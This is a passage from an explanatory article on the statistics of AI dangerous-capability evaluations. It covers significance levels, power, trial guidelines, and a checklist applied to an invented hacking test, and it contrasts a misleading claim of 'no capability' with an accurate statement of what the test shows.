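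STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still report ten failures that rule out almost nothing. Its summary checklist has no item for power or for the correlation between repeated runs, so readers may have to work out how much independent evidence a test provides.

For uplift trials, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers register their plan, choose a main outcome and a threshold for practical importance in advance, calculate statistical power, and report effect sizes with 95% confidence intervals. It also cautions that a large p-value does not show that an effect is absent, and suggests equivalence testing for claims of little or no effect.

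The guidelines recommend a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives could mislead a young field. But a trial with 80% power at the usual 0.05 level has only about 50% power at 0.005, and restoring the 80% takes about 70% more participants. If developers test the null of "no uplift" at 0.005 without enlarging the trial, they will miss more real dangers. With the reversed null, the same level makes it harder to clear a dangerous model, and corresponds to treating a missed danger as 199 times as bad as a false alarm.

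The guidelines also call for a main analysis that compares the groups as originally assigned, and a check that estimates the effect on people who actually used the AI. The check is especially important for a claim of absence.

### What to demand of a null result

The table applies seven questions to the hypothetical hacking test from earlier, in which a model failed all ten runs of each of ten tasks. The danger threshold is 5%.

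| Item | What to ask | Answer for the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | Which statement did the p-value test? | "The success rate is at least 5%", p = 0.40 |
| Threshold | What level is dangerous, why, and when did the evaluators choose it? | 5% per attempt, chosen before the test from the number of attempts an attacker could make |
| Counts | How many successes and attempts were there on each task? | 0 of 10 on each of ten tasks |
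| Independent trials | How much independent evidence do the runs provide? | About 18 runs' worth, if the correlation within tasks is 0.5 |
| Upper bound | What is the highest success rate that the data do not reject? | 15%, at 95% confidence |
| Power | How likely was the test to clear a harmless model? | It had no chance, because even a perfect run of failures leaves p at 0.40 |
| Elicitation | What tools, budget and safeguards did the model have, and was it still improving at the limit? | Standard tools, 50 million tokens, no safeguards; partial progress was still rising |

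The evaluators could have spotted the problem before they started by calculating the test's power. They needed at least 59 unrelated tasks with no successes to reject a 5% success rate at the 0.05 level, and at least 90 to meet the 0.99 bar.

A developer might summarise this test in one misleading sentence:

> In 100 attempts, the model showed no significant hacking ability (p = 1), so it does not have this dangerous capability.

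The p-value of 1 comes from testing "the success rate is at most 5%", which no run of failures can count against. An accurate version would be:

> The model failed all ten runs of each of ten hacking tasks. After allowing for similarity between runs, we cannot rule out success rates of up to about 15% on tasks like these, which is above our 5% danger threshold. The model was also still making progress when it reached the token limit.
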